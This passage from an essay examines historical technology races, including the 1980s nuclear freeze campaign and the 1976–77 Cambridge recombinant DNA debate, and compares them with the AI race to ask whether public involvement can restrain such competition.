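The campaign alarmed President Reagan's administration. Robert McFarlane, who became his national security adviser, later told Wittner that officials had feared losing both congressional support for new weapons and votes in the 1984 election. The White House set up a group of officials from several departments to regain control of the debate, as *The SDI* also describes. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets were directing it.

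The nuclear freeze campaign did not achieve a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost that year's presidential election by a wide margin. Yet in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, and in 1991 they signed START I, which cut their long-range nuclear forces.

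Wittner gives the protesters much of the credit. In April 1982, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." The following year, during large protests, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, met Western campaigners and said that his new thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups.

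President George H. W. Bush gave the opposite account in 1992, saying that the government had ignored the freeze movement and won through strength. The historian John Lewis Gaddis has taken a similar view. Wittner points out in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American military power had intimidated them. They knew what they had been thinking, but they also had an obvious reason not to admit giving in.

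Wittner overstates his case when he says that the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. The Soviet Union was collapsing by then, which would have changed the arms race even without protests. Critics also object that the movement had little influence in Reagan's second term, when he signed the 1987 treaty.

Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, finds that antinuclear protests had much more effect on when governments negotiated than on what they agreed to. Reagan wanted to finish building new weapons before talking to the Soviets, but pressure from the nuclear freeze campaign led him to start sooner. In the 1950s, protests against nuclear testing pushed President Eisenhower to prioritize a test ban over ideas he preferred. Knopf took part in the freeze protests as a student and began his research to find out whether they had made any difference.

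He also tested the idea statistically in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek arms talks during the Cold War. This is better evidence than one president's change of tone, but fear of war can lead people to protest and presidents to negotiate, so the effect of protest is hard to separate from the effect of fear.

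The ballot measures of autumn 1982 cannot have started the talks on missiles in Europe, which began in November 1981, or those on long-range weapons, which began in June 1982. The wider campaign could have influenced the later talks. The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, written at the time, credited the earlier talks to antinuclear feeling among Europeans, who could not vote in American elections. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* likewise describes pressure from West European leaders that split the Reagan administration in early 1981.

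William Knoblauch's book takes a position between Wittner's and Bush's. According to the review *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), Knoblauch neither claims that the protesters forced Reagan to pursue arms control nor dismisses them as ineffective for missing many of their goals.

### Gene splicing in Cambridge

In the 1970s, biologists were competing to use recombinant DNA, a method of moving genes from one organism to another. Some feared that an altered microbe could escape and cause disease. Scientists put off the most worrying experiments in 1974. The next year they met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on precautions, but they did not plan to give the laboratories' neighbours a say.

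Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at P3, the second-highest of four containment levels. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the university's public notice mentioned work on viruses and tumours but not recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists objected, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal review. In June 1976 a local newspaper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover.

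Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, called public hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. The council also asked for a board to examine the risks, and later extended the moratorium by another three months.

The city manager, James Sullivan, wrote in a memo (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he chose ordinary residents because supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over any neutral members, and because it would be hard to find a knowledgeable scientist who hadn't already taken a side. His board included a nurse, a structural engineer, a specialist in infectious diseases and a former mayor. Sullivan picked them himself, whereas today's citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lot.

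The board's members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. They unanimously recommended allowing the research under slightly stricter rules than the federal government's. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and adopted the board's conditions. The city prohibited work that needed the highest containment level and set up its own committee to oversee the rest. Laboratory technicians gained seats on the universities' safety boards, according to the National Library of Medicine.

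Councillor Barbara Ackermann defended the research with a local version of the argument that a rival will do it anyway. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes her as saying that if scientists could not work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont." She was partly right that the work would move. While Harvard's laboratory was unfinished, some Harvard biologists borrowed space elsewhere, and the chemist Walter Gilbert took important gene-cloning experiments to a British biological-warfare laboratory. The virologist David Baltimore wrote, "We need to be cloning now," and complained that the city had banned work that federal rules allowed.

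The rules did not drive the industry away. The federal guidelines bound only scientists with federal funding, but in 1981 Cambridge extended its own rules to private companies. The city had earlier repealed its rules by accident, and one of those companies, Biogen, had pointed out the mistake. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but resisted annual permit applications because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building. Scheffler argues that companies valued knowing what the city would allow. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, similarly credit the strict rules with anchoring the industry in Cambridge.

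Being near the universities is an obvious alternative explanation. Biogen's advisers said the company had to be close to Harvard or MIT, and in California biotechnology also grew around companies that avoided towns with strict rules. But the Genetics Institute first tried neighbouring Somerville, which was just as convenient and had no rules. About 200 residents turned up to question the plan, the city considered a ban, and the company gave up on the site. It settled in Cambridge in 1982, after another dispute in Boston. This supports Scheffler's account, though only for companies that already wanted to be near those universities.

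Scientists on both sides of the dispute praised the board's work, but Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, regretted that it considered only health and safety, not who would profit from genetic engineering or what people would use it for. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who took part in the research at the time, later said that the debate had ignored bioterrorism. The feared epidemics never came, so we cannot know from Cambridge's experience how well its precautions would have worked against a serious danger.

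### How AI differs

| Race | What the public knew when the main decision came | Who ran the work | Local effects | Who could limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Very little | The US government | Few before testing began | The president |
| Moon | The goal and the approximate cost | The US government | Jobs at space centres and factories | The president and Congress |
| Nuclear arms in the 1980s | The general size and danger of the arsenals | Two governments | Missile bases | Two governments |
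| Gene splicing in Cambridge | Little until the newspaper story | Universities, then companies | A laboratory and its waste | The city council, within Cambridge |
| AI | The products, but little about unreleased models | Mostly companies | Data centres | Several American developers, dozens of Chinese ones and their governments |

AI is less secret than the hydrogen bomb was, because hundreds of millions of people use it. But they use finished products, while companies test their newest models in private. The public is closer to the position of Cambridge residents who knew that Harvard had laboratories but not what it planned to do in them. Disagreement among scientists brought the Cambridge plan into the open, and AI researchers have also made their fears public. The government classified Fermi and Rabi's objections to the hydrogen bomb, so they could not publish them.

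Private ownership removes one way of stopping a race. Congress could have ended Apollo by refusing to pay for it, but AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop them. Cambridge shows that a government can regulate companies effectively if they have a strong reason to stay. AI companies may be less tied to one place, particularly when they choose where to build data centres.

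Visible local effects made it easier for Cambridge to act. Vellucci talked about sewers, and the city already had legal powers over public health. A proposed data centre gives residents a similar local issue to organise around. But a vote on a data centre doesn't set rules for AI development, as the Cambridge board did for the dangerous experiments.

The number of competitors is another problem. Reagan and Gorbachev could reach a deal between two governments that owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would also have to bind many companies, and compliance would be harder to check. Fermi and Rabi expected instruments to detect a hydrogen bomb test from abroad, but training an AI model causes no explosion for them to detect. Inspectors might find a large data centre without knowing what its computers were doing.

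The Moon race also had a clear finish. After July 1969, Americans could say they had won and spend less. Scott observes in *Beyond the Space Race* that AI has no equivalent of a landing, since each system builds on the last and people do not agree on what AGI means. A company or country that takes the lead in AI can always find a reason to keep going.

### What four cases can support

Each is only one case, but the Cambridge board shows that ordinary people can reach a sensible decision about difficult science, and Apollo shows that a democratic government can run an expensive race while most voters think it costs too much.

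But we cannot judge from four cases how often public involvement works, especially since they are famous and were not picked at random. They also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. Truman decided in secret, but also alone and within months of a Soviet atomic test, whereas the Cambridge council met in public about a few local laboratories, with no foreign enemy to consider. We also cannot know how the 1980s would have gone without the freeze campaign, or with the campaign but without Gorbachev.

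All four cases are American, and three are from the Cold War. They offer little evidence about how Chinese citizens might influence an AI race, or whether their government would respond to them as Reagan may have responded to his critics.

Other cases could suggest a different answer. The United States raced Britain, France and the Soviet Union to build a supersonic airliner. Congress stopped funding the American plane in 1971 after a campaign against its noise, pollution and cost, even though the rival planes were already flying.
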